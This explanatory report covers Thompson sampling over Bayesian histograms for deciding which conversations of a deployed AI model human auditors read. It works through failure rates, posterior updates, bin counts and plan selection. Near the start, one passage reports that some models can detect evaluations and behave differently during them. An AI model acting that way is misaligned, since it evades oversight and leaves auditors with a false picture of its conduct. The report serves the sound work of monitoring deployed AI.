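# Thompson Sampling over Bayesian Histograms for Auditing Deployed AI Models

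## The problem of auditing a deployed model with too few reviewers

Thompson sampling over Bayesian histograms is a statistical method for deciding where to look for rare events when each check takes a lot of work. People who oversee a released AI model could use it to decide which of the model's conversations to read. The method orders the conversations along a single scale and estimates how often the model fails in each part of that scale. The estimate is a Bayesian histogram, a bar chart that gives a probability to each possible height of a bar. To choose what to read next, Thompson sampling draws one height per bar according to these probabilities and picks the plan that would be best if the drawn heights were correct.

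*Adaptive Sensor Placement for Continuous Spaces* (Grant, Boukouvalas and colleagues, 2019) presents the method as a way to place sensors along a line to detect events, and tests it on simulated data. The paper does not discuss AI auditing. How well the method works for auditing depends on how closely a stream of conversations resembles a line with events scattered along it.

In this report, an audit is a search for failures in a set of model inputs and outputs, carried out by people or with their help. A failure is any output or action that breaks the standard the auditors apply, such as usable instructions for making a poisonous gas or a harmful reply to someone in a crisis.

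### Why failures remain after testing

Developers test models before release on far fewer queries than the models receive once deployed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put a typical evaluation set at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. If one query in 100,000 produces a failure, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 1% chance of containing at least one failure, while a day with a billion queries contains about 10,000. A model that passes on a query once may also fail on it later, because the same query can produce a different output each time. Jones and colleagues found many queries that produced the unwanted behaviour with a low probability, often below 1%, including queries that the model refused on most attempts.

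One response is to extrapolate from a small sample of queries. Jones and colleagues estimated the probability of a bad output for each test query, then extended the trend in the ten riskiest queries to much larger numbers of queries. Their forecasts of the risk at 90,000 queries, made from a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of the misuse cases. Such forecasts could help a developer decide whether to release a model. But they assumed that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and the forecasts don't identify which part of the traffic will contain the failures.

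Another approach is to produce the rare failures on purpose and study them in advance. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for doing this on a small open model, using behaviours that appeared in from one in ten responses to one in 100,000. No method was efficient and also reproduced the range of bad responses the model gives on its own.

Real use also differs in kind from testing. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) draw on three workshops and 87 papers. They point out that controlled tests leave out most of the variety of real interactions, and that some models can detect an evaluation and may behave differently during one. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* states more firmly that some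 models can tell the two settings apart and alter their behaviour accordingly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a recent case in which limited internal use of a model exposed failures that the company's existing evaluations had missed.

### Why reviewers see so little

By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, or roughly 29,000 a second, according to UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*.

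No plausible number of reviewers could keep up with all of a deployed model's conversations. Rao and colleagues list several barriers to monitoring deployed systems: human monitoring is hard to scale, staff and computing are expensive, and qualified people are hard to hire. Privacy also limits review, since conversations can contain medical or personal details that a company may not want its staff to read without good reason.

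Software already does some of the reviewing. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, which automatically block responses that go against the model's safety training. When the company detects users who are planning to harm others, it passes their conversations to "a small team" of human reviewers. OpenAI also acknowledges that some content that should have been blocked got through, usually because the classifier underestimated how severe it was. A classifier can therefore be wrong about any one conversation, but its scores may still be a good guide to where people should look. This requires only that failures be more common at some scores than at others.

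### Putting conversations on an axis

The method needs every input to have a position on an axis, given as a number between 0 and 1. Several measures could supply this number, and the choice matters a lot.

A classifier's risk score is the most obvious way to choose which responses to review, but the failure rate doesn't necessarily rise steadily with the score. If software automatically blocks the highest-scoring responses, many of the failures that still reach users could score just below the blocking threshold. And if the classifier doesn't detect some kind of harm, those failures will have low scores, so reviewers are unlikely to check them.

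Conversation length is another axis. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions", because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as the conversation grows. Its example was a model that correctly points to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but after many messages gives an answer that goes against the safeguards. The statement gives no failure rates by length, so it supports the choice of axis but doesn't show how steeply failures rise. The pattern may also have changed since then. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports the company's later figure of over 95% reliability for an updated GPT-5 in longer, more challenging conversations, and OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced further work on risk that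 emerges over time.

Time since release is a third possible axis. Users find new tasks for a model, and developers add features or change the safeguards around it, so conversations from its first week may differ from those in its twentieth. Position 0 could stand for launch day and position 1 for the end of the first year. This axis works only if the developer keeps logs, because reviewers need to read conversations from earlier weeks. It also fits poorly with the basic method's assumption that the failure rate at each point on the axis stays the same from one auditing period to the next.

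Each of these axes reduces a conversation to one number, and conversations with the same number may have little else in common. If failures are spread evenly along the chosen axis, a conversation's position on it does not help the auditors judge whether the conversation is worth reading.

### Rates, rounds and the price of looking

Auditing proceeds in rounds, each a period such as a week in which the auditors choose a plan, carry it out and record what they find. A sweep is an audit of the whole axis in one round. With traffic as heavy as ChatGPT's, even in a sweep the auditors can read only a sample from each part of the axis.

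The failure rate λ(x) is the expected number of failures per unit length of the axis at point x in one round. Since the whole axis has length 1, a constant rate of 8 would mean eight expected failures per sweep. The same rate over one eighth of the axis would mean one expected failure.

Grant and colleagues assume that events follow a Poisson process, which in auditing means that failures occur independently along the axis with density λ(x). The number of failures in any stretch varies from round to round, and its average is the area under λ over that stretch. If the average is 1, the chance of finding none is e⁻¹, or about 37%. Independence is a strong assumption for AI failures, since one newly discovered trick can produce hundreds of them at once.

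Looking has a price. The audit price, C, is the cost of auditing one unit of the axis for one round, counted in failures found. If C is 3, a full sweep costs as much as finding three failures is worth. The expected reward of an audit plan A, meaning the set of stretches that the auditors read, is

r(A) = ∫_A (λ(x) − C) dx

A plan's value is the sum, over everything it covers, of the failure rate minus C, the penalty for auditing. A stretch is worth auditing when its failure rate is above C. Grant and colleagues add the practical limit that a plan can contain at most one separate stretch per sensor.

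The choice of C depends on the team's values as much as its budget. A team looking for failures that could kill someone would set C far lower than a team looking for rude replies.

### An example with eight bins

Suppose a chatbot's traffic is spread evenly over a risk score from 0 to 1, as it would be if the score were a percentile rank. The auditors divide the score into eight equal bins, numbered from lowest risk to highest. A sweep means reading 1,000 conversations, so auditing one bin means reading 125. The price C is 3, so one bin costs 3 × 0.125 = 0.375. The true failure rates, which the auditors do not know, are as follows.

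| Bins | True rate λ | Expected failures per bin audited | Cost per bin | Net reward per bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.375 | −0.3125 |
| 7 | 8 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.375 | −0.25 |

The best plan is to audit bin 7 alone. It yields one expected failure per round, and subtracting 0.375 for the audit leaves a net reward of 0.625. Adding bin 8, which holds the highest scores, lowers the net reward to 0.375. Auditing every bin finds 1.5 failures on average, but subtracting 3 for the audit leaves a net reward of -1.5 per round.

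Without the risk score, these auditors would have no reason to read any conversations, because randomly chosen ones fail at an average rate of 1.5 per thousand, half the rate that would justify reading them. In bin 7 the rate is 8 per thousand. Reading only bin 7 is the best choice as long as C, the number of failures per thousand needed to justify reading, is between 1 and 8. Below 1, bin 8 is also worth reading, and below 0.5 the auditors should read from every bin.

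### Learning from what the auditors happen to read

That table would solve the problem if the auditors knew the true rates, but they have to learn the rates from their own audits. Each audit reveals failures only in the stretch it covers, which is called partial observation. A week spent on bin 7 gives no information about bin 3, so an empty record for bin 3 may mean either that the model behaves well there or that nobody looked.

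Auditors therefore face a tradeoff between exploring (reading stretches they know little about) and exploiting (reading stretches where they expect to find failures). A weekly sweep gathers the most information but, in the example, loses money every week. Reading only where past results look promising costs less but can go badly wrong.

Suppose that the auditors begin with one full sweep and then follow the averages. The sweep finds a single failure, in bin 3, and none in bin 7. About one first sweep in seven misses bin 7 while finding something elsewhere. Because bin 3 covers an eighth of the axis, one failure gives it an estimated rate of 8, well above the rate that justifies an audit, so the auditors read bin 3 again. They find nothing, and the estimate drops to 4. After another empty audit it drops to 2.7, which is too low to justify a further one. No bin now appears worth auditing, so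 the auditors stop and collect no more evidence that could correct them. With weekly rounds, by the end of the first year they have given up a net reward worth about 30 failures.

A repeated choice of this kind is a bandit problem, named after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown payouts, plays one at a time and sees only what that machine pays. In the textbook version there are finitely many machines, so the gambler can try each one. In an audit, a stretch can start and end at any point, such as 0.71 and 0.88 or 0.712 and 0.88, so there are infinitely many options and no one can try them all. Statisticians call this version a continuum-armed bandit.

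The auditors can still learn because their options overlap. An audit from 0.71 to 0.88 also gives information about every other plan that covers part of that range. The auditors see where each failure fell as well as how many there were, whereas in the usual continuum-armed bandit the player picks a point and gets back one noisy number. Grant and colleagues use this extra detail by dividing the axis into bins and keeping a tally for each, so that a plan becomes a choice of whole bins. The auditors who gave up on bin 7 also kept tallies, but they had no record of how little they had learned from a single audit of 125 conversations that found no failures.

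## Estimating where failures occur with a Bayesian histogram

A Bayesian histogram keeps a distribution over each bin's possible failure rates, which starts out wide and narrows as the auditors read more from that bin. The distribution therefore reflects how much evidence the auditors have, while the average failure rate on record does not. If audits of bin 7 find no failures, the average is zero after one audit and still zero after fifty, although fifty audits are much better evidence that the model behaves well there.

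Gugushvili, van der Meulen and colleagues developed the estimate in *Fast and scalable non-parametric Bayesian inference for Poisson point processes* (2018) for observers who see every event in every round. Grant and colleagues adapted it for observers who, like auditors, see only the stretches chosen for each round.

### The posterior for one bin

Grant and colleagues cut the axis into K bins of equal width, Δ = 1/K. For each bin they estimate the average failure rate,

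ψ = K ∫_bin λ(x) dx

A bin's ψ is the expected number of failures in the bin divided by its width. Bin 7 in the earlier example has one expected failure per audit and a width of one eighth, so its ψ is 8. Dividing by the width keeps the estimates comparable when the bins later become narrower. It also hides how failures vary within a bin, so a narrow spike of failures only raises the bin's average.

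Each bin starts with a prior, a distribution over the failure rates that the auditors consider plausible before reading any conversations. Grant and colleagues use a Gamma distribution, a standard choice for unknown positive numbers, with density proportional to ψ^(α−1) e^(−βψ). They cut it off at a maximum rate, λ_max, for the sake of their mathematical proofs. In their simulations, they set λ_max to ten times the true maximum so that the cut-off would have no practical effect. Auditors who read 1,000 conversations in a sweep and count at most one failure in each could safely set λ_max to 1,000.

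Now suppose that the auditors have covered a bin in N different rounds and found H failures in it. If failures follow a Poisson process, H has a Poisson distribution with mean NΔψ. The probability of finding exactly H failures is then proportional to ψ^H e^(−NΔψ). Bayes' rule multiplies this by the prior, which gives

ψ^(α+H−1) e^(−(β+NΔ)ψ)

The result is another Gamma distribution with the same cut-off, where α + H has replaced α and β + NΔ has replaced β. To update a bin, the auditors add the failures they found to α and the exposure to β. As long as the cut-off is high enough to ignore, the posterior mean is

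(α + H) / (β + NΔ)

The parameter β is a rate, the inverse of a scale, although Grant and colleagues call α and β "shape and scale" parameters. If β were a scale, every blank audit would increase the estimated failure rate, because a larger scale stretches a Gamma distribution towards higher values. With the prior in the example below, eight blank audits would multiply the estimate by seven. The posterior mean that Gugushvili and colleagues derive confirms that β is a rate. The word "scale" also appears in Grant's doctoral thesis, *Poisson Process Bandits* (2019), which includes a later version of the sensor paper. Many statistical libraries define the Gamma distribution by its scale, and in those the correct input is 1/(β + NΔ).

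### Eight failures and eight blanks

In their simulations, Grant and colleagues set α to 0.5 and β to 0.5/C. The prior mean, α/β, is then C, so every bin starts with the expected failure rate at which an audit breaks even. When C is 3, β is one sixth, and the prior has the same weight as finding half a failure in a sixth of a sweep, or about 167 conversations.

The table gives the posterior for a single bin of width one eighth after different audit results.

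| Audits of the bin | Failures found | Exposure in sweeps | Posterior mean | Chance that the rate is above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 32% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.125 | 1.7 | 19% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.125 | 5.1 | 63% |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.8% |
| 8 | 8 | 1 | 7.3 | 98% |

If eight audits find eight failures, the estimated mean is 8.5 / 1.167, or about 7.3. The prior pulls the estimate slightly from the raw average of 8 towards its mean of 3. If the eight audits find none, the estimated mean is 0.5 / 1.167, or about 0.43. The prior keeps this estimate above zero, which is sensible after reading only 1,000 conversations from the bin.

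The auditors in the earlier example gave up on bin 7 after a single blank audit. Under the posterior, bin 7 still has a 19% chance of a rate high enough to justify reading it, although its mean of 1.7 is too low. Bin 3, where their first sweep found its only failure, starts with a mean of 5.1 rather than 8, and falls to 3.6 and then 2.8 after two blank audits. A team that followed posterior means would therefore abandon both bins on the same schedule as before. The extra information is in the width of the distribution, which helps the auditors only if their rule for choosing audits uses it.

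A narrower prior can make results much worse. In the thesis, Grant tested Thompson sampling with Gamma priors on a related search problem with a fixed set of cells, in which the highest true rate was 20. With a prior mean of 1, the median loss over 2,000 rounds, on the thesis's scaled measure, was about 242 when the prior variance was 1 and about 14 when it was 10. Grant concluded that the method is especially likely to perform poorly when the prior mean is below the true rates, because a few early observations can make it settle on a bad choice.

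The prior in the sensor paper is wide by comparison. Its variance is 2C², or 18 in the example, so a single failure changes the estimate a lot. But it ties the expected failure rate to the audit price C, which is a different quantity. A team that sets C very low because the failures are severe also starts with a very low expected rate, and with so large a β that blank audits hardly change the estimate. Such a team would do better to base the prior on what it knows about the model.

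### Comparing bins with unequal audit histories

Auditors who concentrate on promising stretches soon read far more from some bins than from others. Suppose they have audited bin 7 in 40 rounds and found 40 failures, and audited bin 8 in eight rounds and found one. The raw counts differ by a factor of 40, but much of that difference comes from where the auditors looked. Bin 7's exposure is five sweeps, and bin 8's is one. Dividing the counts by exposure gives 8 failures per sweep for bin 7 and 1 for bin 8, which are the true rates in this example. The posterior means are 7.8 and 1.3.

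The posteriors also show how reliable each estimate is. The standard deviation is about 1.2 for bin 7, a sixth of its mean, and about 1.05 for bin 8, four fifths of its mean. A map of raw counts would show only that most known failures came from bin 7, and a map of average rates would not show the difference in reliability.

The correction assumes that every audit of a bin is equally thorough. If the auditors read 125 conversations from bin 7 one week and 60 the next, counting both as full audits would make the failure rate look lower than it is. They can avoid this by measuring exposure in conversations read rather than in rounds.

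Exposure also lets the auditors split bins without losing earlier results. Grant and colleagues always double the number of bins, which cuts every bin in half. If the auditors go from eight bins to sixteen, bin 7 becomes one bin from 0.75 to 0.8125 and another from 0.8125 to 0.875. Every past audit of bin 7 covered both halves, so each half keeps N = 8 audits, but its exposure falls from one sweep to half a sweep because it is half as wide. The auditors then sort the eight known failures by position. If six lie in the lower half and two in the upper half, the posterior means become 9.75 and 3.75.

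To do this, the auditors need to have stored the position of each failure as well as a weekly total for each bin. Doubling the number of bins also lets them keep using past results. If they went from eight bins to nine instead, the boundaries would shift, and some past audits would cover only part of a new bin. The auditors would have to leave out those results, because the formulas count an audit only when it covered the whole bin.

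Splitting a bin increases the prior's influence on the estimates, because each half gets the full prior again, with the weight of a sixth of a sweep, but only half the data. The average of the two new means is 6.75, further from the raw average of 8 than the 7.3 before the split. Repeated splitting without enough new audits would make the estimates depend mostly on the prior.

### How many bins to use

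The best number of bins, K, grows with how much the auditors have read. Suppose the failure rate changes by at most L per unit of the axis. Within a bin of width 1/K it can vary by at most L/K, so treating it as constant adds a squared error of at most L²/K². After n sweeps, each bin has an exposure of n/K, and the variance of its estimated rate is about ψK/n. Doubling K cuts the bound on the squared error to a quarter but doubles the variance. The sum of the two is smallest when K grows in proportion to the cube root of n.

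Wide bins also restrict the audit plan, since a plan consists of whole bins. If the range worth reading is 0.77 to 0.86, auditors with eight bins have to read everything from 0.75 to 0.875. Grant and colleagues weigh this extra reading against the accuracy of the estimates and arrive at the same cube-root growth, which their regret theorem requires.

In practice they double the number of bins each time the cube root of the round number doubles, which means each time the round number grows eightfold. A team that starts with eight bins in round 1 would move to 16 in round 8, 32 in round 64 and 64 in round 512. With weekly rounds, the move to 64 bins would come after almost ten years. The team would spend nearly all of its first year with 16 bins, so its starting number of bins matters more than the schedule.

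The theory determines how fast the number of bins should grow with the amount of data, but not what number to start from. Gugushvili and colleagues tried choosing the number of bins that made the observed events most probable. On simulated data, this gave 4 bins for 46 events and 7 for 215, which they considered too few to show the shape of the curve.

Grant and colleagues compared three schedules for adding bins in a simulation with one sensor and an audit price of 10. The number of bins grew in proportion to the number of rounds (the linear schedule), to its square root or to its cube root. The true event rate had a single smooth peak of about 12 in the middle of the axis, so the best plan was to cover the stretch from 0.3 to 0.7. They ran each schedule ten times for 1,024 rounds, starting from four bins.

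By round 1,024 the cube-root schedule had reached 32 bins and the linear schedule 2,048. The cube-root schedule had much lower regret, and its estimates were close to the true curve in the region that mattered. Under the linear schedule, most bins held very little data, so their estimates depended heavily on the prior. Even if the sensor covers a bin in all 1,024 rounds, with 2,048 bins that bin gets an exposure of only half a sweep, which yields about six events at the peak. With 32 bins, the same coverage gives an exposure of 32 sweeps and about 380 events.

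This is good evidence against splitting bins too fast, but weaker evidence for the cube root in particular. The square-root schedule did almost as well, which surprised Grant and colleagues. They also tested the schedules on only one curve, a smooth hump, which suits a histogram of equal bins. They suggest varying the bin widths in future versions, with narrow bins where there are many observations and wide ones elsewhere. This would suit an audit where most of the failures lie in a small part of the axis.

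### How quickly the estimate improves

Grant and colleagues support the cube root with a convergence result that they attribute to Gugushvili and colleagues. The result assumes that the failure rates at any two points differ by at most a constant times the distance between them to the power h, where h is a measure of smoothness between 0 and 1. At h = 1, this limits how steep the curve can be. Grant and colleagues bound the expected error after t rounds by t^(−2h/(2h+1)), when every round covers the whole axis and the number of bins grows as t^(1/3). They measure the error with the L2 norm, the square root of the average squared gap between the estimated curve and the true one.

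In the original theorem, Gugushvili and colleagues prove that the expected squared error of the posterior mean shrinks in proportion to n^(−2h/(2h+1)), where n is the number of complete observations. They prove separately that the whole posterior converges to the true curve at the square root of that rate, n^(−h/(2h+1)).

For a curve with limited steepness, the unsquared error therefore falls as n^(−1/3), while the version in the sensor paper implies n^(−2/3). To cut their error to a tenth, auditors would need 1,000 times as many sweeps, rather than the roughly 32 times implied by the misquoted rate.

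The number of bins in the original theorem also depends on the smoothness h. It grows as n^(1/(2h+1)), which is the cube root of n only when h = 1. Grant's thesis leaves the error unsquared and changes the number of bins to t^(h/(2h+1)), which agrees with Gugushvili and colleagues only when h = 1. But the thesis also assumes that the failure rate has limited steepness, and the cube root is correct under that assumption. These differences don't affect the theorem on regret, because its proof uses separate bounds on the error in each bin.

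Even the correct convergence rate is optimistic for auditing. It requires a sweep in every round, which selective auditing is meant to avoid, and estimates for bins that the auditors seldom read will improve more slowly. It also requires a continuous failure rate. If software blocks every response above a certain risk score, the rate of failures reaching users may drop suddenly at that score. A bin containing that score would average two very different rates, and more audits would not fix the estimate until the auditors split the bin.

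### Sharing information between neighbouring bins

The histogram updates each bin using only that bin's results, which can waste a lot of reading. In the example, bins 1 to 6 all have a true rate of 0.5. Suppose the auditors read 125 conversations from each and find no failures. Each bin then has a posterior mean of 1.7 and a 19% chance of a rate above 3. If the auditors had known that the six bins shared one rate, they could have combined the 750 conversations and gotten a mean of 0.55, with only about a 2% chance of a rate above 3.

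Auditors might reasonably expect neighbouring bins to have similar rates, though they would rarely know that several bins have exactly the same rate. Gugushvili and colleagues build this expectation into a second version of their histogram, using a chain prior in which each bin's rate is likely to be close to the previous bin's. One parameter, estimated from the data, controls how close. If it goes to zero, the link between bins disappears and the method reduces to the independent histogram.

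In the simulations, the linked version usually did better. With many bins, the independent estimates varied more from one bin to the next and tended to have wider uncertainty bands. The linked estimates changed little when the number of bins changed, which would help auditors who have no good way to choose that number. The independent version had a slightly narrower band in one test, where it had a more informative prior and only nine bins.

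Other models replace the separate bars with a continuous curve. Mutný and Krause (2021), in *No-regret Algorithms for Capturing Events in Poisson Point Processes*, assume that the event rate belongs to a known family of smooth functions. The family is defined by a kernel, a formula for how strongly the rates at two points resemble each other. The method still divides the space into small regions, but it fits one curve to all of them and allows some counts to be noisier than others. It can use exact event positions or only the totals for each region, so auditors who did not store positions could also use it. Mutný and Krause prove that its average loss per round shrinks towards zero, and they apply it to crime, revenue and environmental data.

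*Sensing Cox Processes via Posterior Sampling and Positive Bases* (Mutný and Krause, 2022) treats the unknown rate as a draw from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves in which nearby points tend to have similar heights. A failure rate can't be negative, but an ordinary Gaussian process allows negative values, so Mutný and Krause restrict it to positive curves and build each curve from pieces that make this restriction easy to impose. Their algorithm, Cox-Thompson, draws a plausible curve and acts as if it were true. It draws the curve using Langevin dynamics, a random walk that tends to move towards more probable curves.

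Mutný and Krause demonstrated the approach on environmental monitoring and crime modelling, and compared it with classical Bayesian experimental design, an older method for planning the most informative measurements. A model of this kind can use information that is lost when bins are treated as independent, since events in one bin may also be evidence about neighbouring bins.

This should help a lot with crime, because a street next to a high-crime street probably has more crime than average. It may help less on an axis like a risk score, where automatic blocking can cause neighboring scores to have very different rates. Auditors could test this on their own records, since the code library that Mutný (2022) released with the later paper contains both Cox-Thompson and a modified version of the algorithm from Grant and colleagues.

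Sharing information between bins could mislead the auditors in the running example, where the true rate is 0.5 in bin 6, 8 in bin 7 and 1 in bin 8. If they found many failures in bin 7 before reading anything from bin 8, a model in which neighbouring bins have similar rates would also raise the estimate for bin 8. The auditors would then need more blank audits to find out that bin 8 is not worth reading. With independent bins, the first blank audit lowers the estimate for bin 8 to 1.7. Mutný and Krause's method can let the expected smoothness vary along the axis, which would help if the auditors knew where the blocking threshold was.

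The main advantages of the independent histogram are speed and simplicity. An update takes two additions per bin, and a computer can draw a plausible rate for each bin directly from its Gamma distribution. Models that link the bins need simulation to produce such draws. The difference in speed hardly matters for auditing, because reading the conversations can take a team days. On a laptop, the linked histogram from Gugushvili and colleagues took about four seconds for 200 bins and nine seconds for 1,000, with almost 178,000 events.

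Simplicity is a better reason to choose the independent histogram. An auditor can check any estimate by hand from the number of failures, the number of audits and the width of the bin. No one has to choose a kernel or decide whether a simulation has run long enough, and an unexpected burst of failures in one bin can't change the estimates elsewhere. These benefits could easily outweigh some wasted data with eight or sixteen bins and steady auditing, but the linked histogram is probably better when there are many bins and few failures. Both histograms use the same counts and exposures, so a team could start with independent bins and link them later without repeating any audits.

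## Choosing what to audit by Thompson sampling

A Bayesian histogram gives the auditors a range of plausible failure rates for each bin, but they still need a rule for choosing what to read. If they followed the posterior means, they would give up on bin 7 after one audit that found nothing, as before. Thompson sampling replaces each mean with a random draw from the posterior, so the auditors still return now and then to a bin they know little about. William Thompson proposed it in 1933 for clinical trials with two treatments. According to *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017), academics largely ignored it for most of the next eight decades, and companies such as Microsoft, Google and Netflix have since adopted it.

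### One round of auditing

Each round of the algorithm from Grant and colleagues has four steps:

1. For each bin, draw one failure rate from the bin's posterior, the Gamma distribution with parameters α + H and β + NΔ.
2. Treat the drawn rates as the true ones and find the plan with the highest reward at price C. The plan must consist of whole bins and have at most U separate stretches.
3. Audit that plan and record the position of every failure.
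4. For each bin in the plan, add the new failures to H and add one to N. Leave the other bins as they were.

In the sensor problem, U is the number of sensors. For an audit team, it could be the number of reviewers, if each takes one continuous stretch. Eight bins can hold at most four stretches with gaps between them, so a U of four or more does not limit the plan. The best plan in step 2 is then simply to read every bin whose drawn rate is above C.

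The draw in step 1 is a plausible failure rate, not a plausible number of failures, and Russo and colleagues warn that people often confuse the two. Suppose the auditors are certain that bin 7 has a rate of 8, or one expected failure per audit. Every draw would be 8, and they would read the bin every week. If they instead simulated a count of failures, it would be zero 37% of the time, and they would skip the bin in those weeks for no good reason.

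The team from the earlier example made a first sweep and found one failure, in bin 3. Under Thompson sampling with no limit on stretches, the team would have a 63% chance of reading bin 3 in the second round and a 19% chance of reading each of the other bins. At 19% a round, it would return to bin 7 after about five rounds on average. That audit would find at least one failure 63% of the time.

### Why the draws match the chance of being best

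The draws come from the posterior, which describes how likely each possible set of true rates is, given the auditors' records. The best plan for the drawn rates therefore has the same probability distribution as the best plan for the true rates. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2014) writes this as

P(A_t = a | history) = P(A* = a | history)

where A_t is the plan chosen in round t and A* is the best plan. If the records imply a 10% chance that reading bins 3 and 7 is the best available plan, the auditors choose exactly that plan 10% of the time. Another name for the rule is probability matching.

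Russo and colleagues illustrate this with three options that each succeed or fail. The player has tried the first two a thousand times each, with success rates of 60% and 40%, and has tried the third only a few times, with an expected success rate of 40%. Thompson sampling picks the first option about 82% of the time, the third about 18% and the second almost never. It favors the third over the second, despite their equal expected rates, because only the third could plausibly turn out to be better than the first.

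These are probabilities under the auditors' model, so they are only as good as the prior and the Poisson assumption.

### How often the auditors return to a blank bin

With the prior from the simulations, α = 0.5 and β = 0.5/C, there is an exact formula for how quickly the auditors lose interest in a bin. After n blank audits, the bin's rate ψ has a Gamma distribution with shape 0.5 and rate parameter b = 0.5/C + nΔ, if the cut-off is high enough to ignore. Multiplying ψ by 2b gives a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which is the distribution of the square of a standard normal variable. If there are enough stretches available, the auditors read the bin whenever the drawn rate is above C, so the probability of another audit is

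P(ψ > C) = P(χ²₁ > 2bC) = P(χ²₁ > 1 + 2nΔC)

In the example Δ is 1/8 and C is 3, so each blank audit raises the threshold by 0.75.

| Blank audits so far | Spent on the bin, in failures | Chance of an audit in the next round | Average wait, in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 32% | 3 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 19% | 5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 11% | 9 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4.6% | 22 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.8% | 123 |

The term nΔC is the total price of the audits of that bin, so the chance of returning depends only on how much the auditors have spent there without finding a failure. Once they have spent the equivalent of three failures, the chance is 0.8%, whatever the price or the width of the bin. At a price of 0.1 instead of 3, it would take 240 audits that find nothing to lower the chance to 0.8%, which is reasonable if the failures are severe enough to justify such a low price.

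Each audit that finds no failure cuts the chance that the bin is audited again by between 31% and 41%, so the auditors soon audit it rarely, but the chance never reaches zero. If the number of bins stayed at eight, a bin that never produced a failure would get about five audits in the first year of weekly rounds. After eight audits without a failure, the average wait for the next one is more than two years, which would delay the discovery of a new kind of failure in that bin.

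Splitting a bin makes the auditors more likely to read it, because each half gets the full prior but only half the exposure. If they split a bin with eight blank audits, the threshold falls from 7 to 4. The chance of reading a given half in the next round is then 4.6%, and the chance of reading at least one half is about 9%, although the auditors have learned nothing new about the bin.

The formula extends to bins with failures. If the auditors have found H failures in n audits of a bin, the chance of another audit is the probability that a chi-squared variable with 1 + 2H degrees of freedom is above 1 + 2nΔC. For example, after one failure in two audits, the chance is 48%.

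A limit on the number of stretches changes these probabilities. The auditors may have to skip an isolated bin whose draw is above C, or read a bin whose draw is below C because it lies between two bins with draws above C.

### Optimistic and occasionally random rules

An upper-confidence-bound rule has no random draw. It gives each bin an optimistic estimate, roughly the highest rate that is still consistent with the evidence, and then chooses the best plan for those estimates. Grant, Leslie and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Policies for Perimeter Surveillance Problems*, developed such a rule for a fixed grid of cells. The version in the sensor paper starts with a full sweep and then uses the estimate

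H/(NΔ) + 2 ln t/(NΔ) + √(6 λ_max ln t/(NΔ))

The first term is the bin's average recorded failure rate. The other two shrink as the auditors read more of the bin and grow slowly with the round number t, so a neglected bin eventually returns to the plan.

This rule's weakness is that its estimates depend heavily on λ_max, the highest rate that the auditors consider possible. Suppose they set it to 8, the true maximum in the example, keep eight bins and never find a failure in bin 1. The estimate for bin 1 would stay above the price of 3 for about 300 consecutive audits, or nearly six years of weekly rounds. If they set λ_max to 1,000, which is a safe choice for Thompson sampling, the estimate would take more than a thousand years to fall to that price.

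Grant and colleagues also tried a modified rule that replaces λ_max with the bin's own average. The last term is then zero for a blank bin, and the auditors would read bin 1 about 21 times in the first year, compared with about five under Thompson sampling. The original rule's mathematical guarantee no longer holds after this change, but the modified rule seemed to work better in practice.

An ε-greedy rule picks the option with the highest average in most rounds and explores in a small fraction of them, ε. In the textbook version, it explores by picking an option uniformly at random. Russo and colleagues object that such a rule keeps exploring an option even when the evidence shows it is poor. In their three-option example, it would explore the second and third options equally often.

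The version in the sensor paper sets ε to 0.01, and in an exploratory round it draws every bin's rate from the prior, ignoring the audit results. A blank bin therefore has a 0.32% chance of an audit in any round, however many times the auditors have read it. Thompson sampling returns to the bin more often than that until it has had eleven blank audits, and less often afterwards. Thompson sampling uses reviewers' time better because it explores less as the evidence builds up.

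### Finding the best plan for the drawn rates

When U is small, the auditors can't read every bin with a high draw. Grant and colleagues solve this with a procedure called action selection by iterative merging, which Grant's thesis credits to Sattar Vakili, a co-author of the sensor paper.

Suppose U is 2, C is 3 and the drawn rates for the eight bins are 4, 1, 5, 2.5, 6, 0, 0 and 7. Subtracting 3 from each rate gives the bins weights of 1, −2, 2, −0.5, 3, −3, −3 and 4, in units of one eighth of a failure. The procedure first joins neighbouring bins whose weights have the same sign. Here it joins only bins 6 and 7, whose combined weight is −6.

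| Stretch | Bin 1 | Bin 2 | Bin 3 | Bin 4 | Bin 5 | Bins 6–7 | Bin 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | −2 | 2 | −0.5 | 3 | −6 | 4 |

Four stretches have positive weights, but the plan can include only two. The procedure now looks for a stretch whose weight, ignoring the sign, is no larger than that of either neighbour. Only bin 4 qualifies, so the procedure merges it with bins 3 and 5 into one stretch with a weight of 2 − 0.5 + 3 = 4.5.

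The weights are now 1, −2, 4.5, −6 and 4. No other stretch qualifies for merging, since the gap at bin 2 outweighs bin 1 and the gap at bins 6 and 7 outweighs both of its neighbours. The procedure keeps the two largest of the three positive stretches, so the plan is to read bins 3 to 5 and bin 8. If the draws were true, the auditors would find 2.56 failures on average, and subtracting 1.5 for the reading would leave a net reward of 1.06. Reading only bins 5 and 8, the two with the highest draws, would give a net reward of 0.875.

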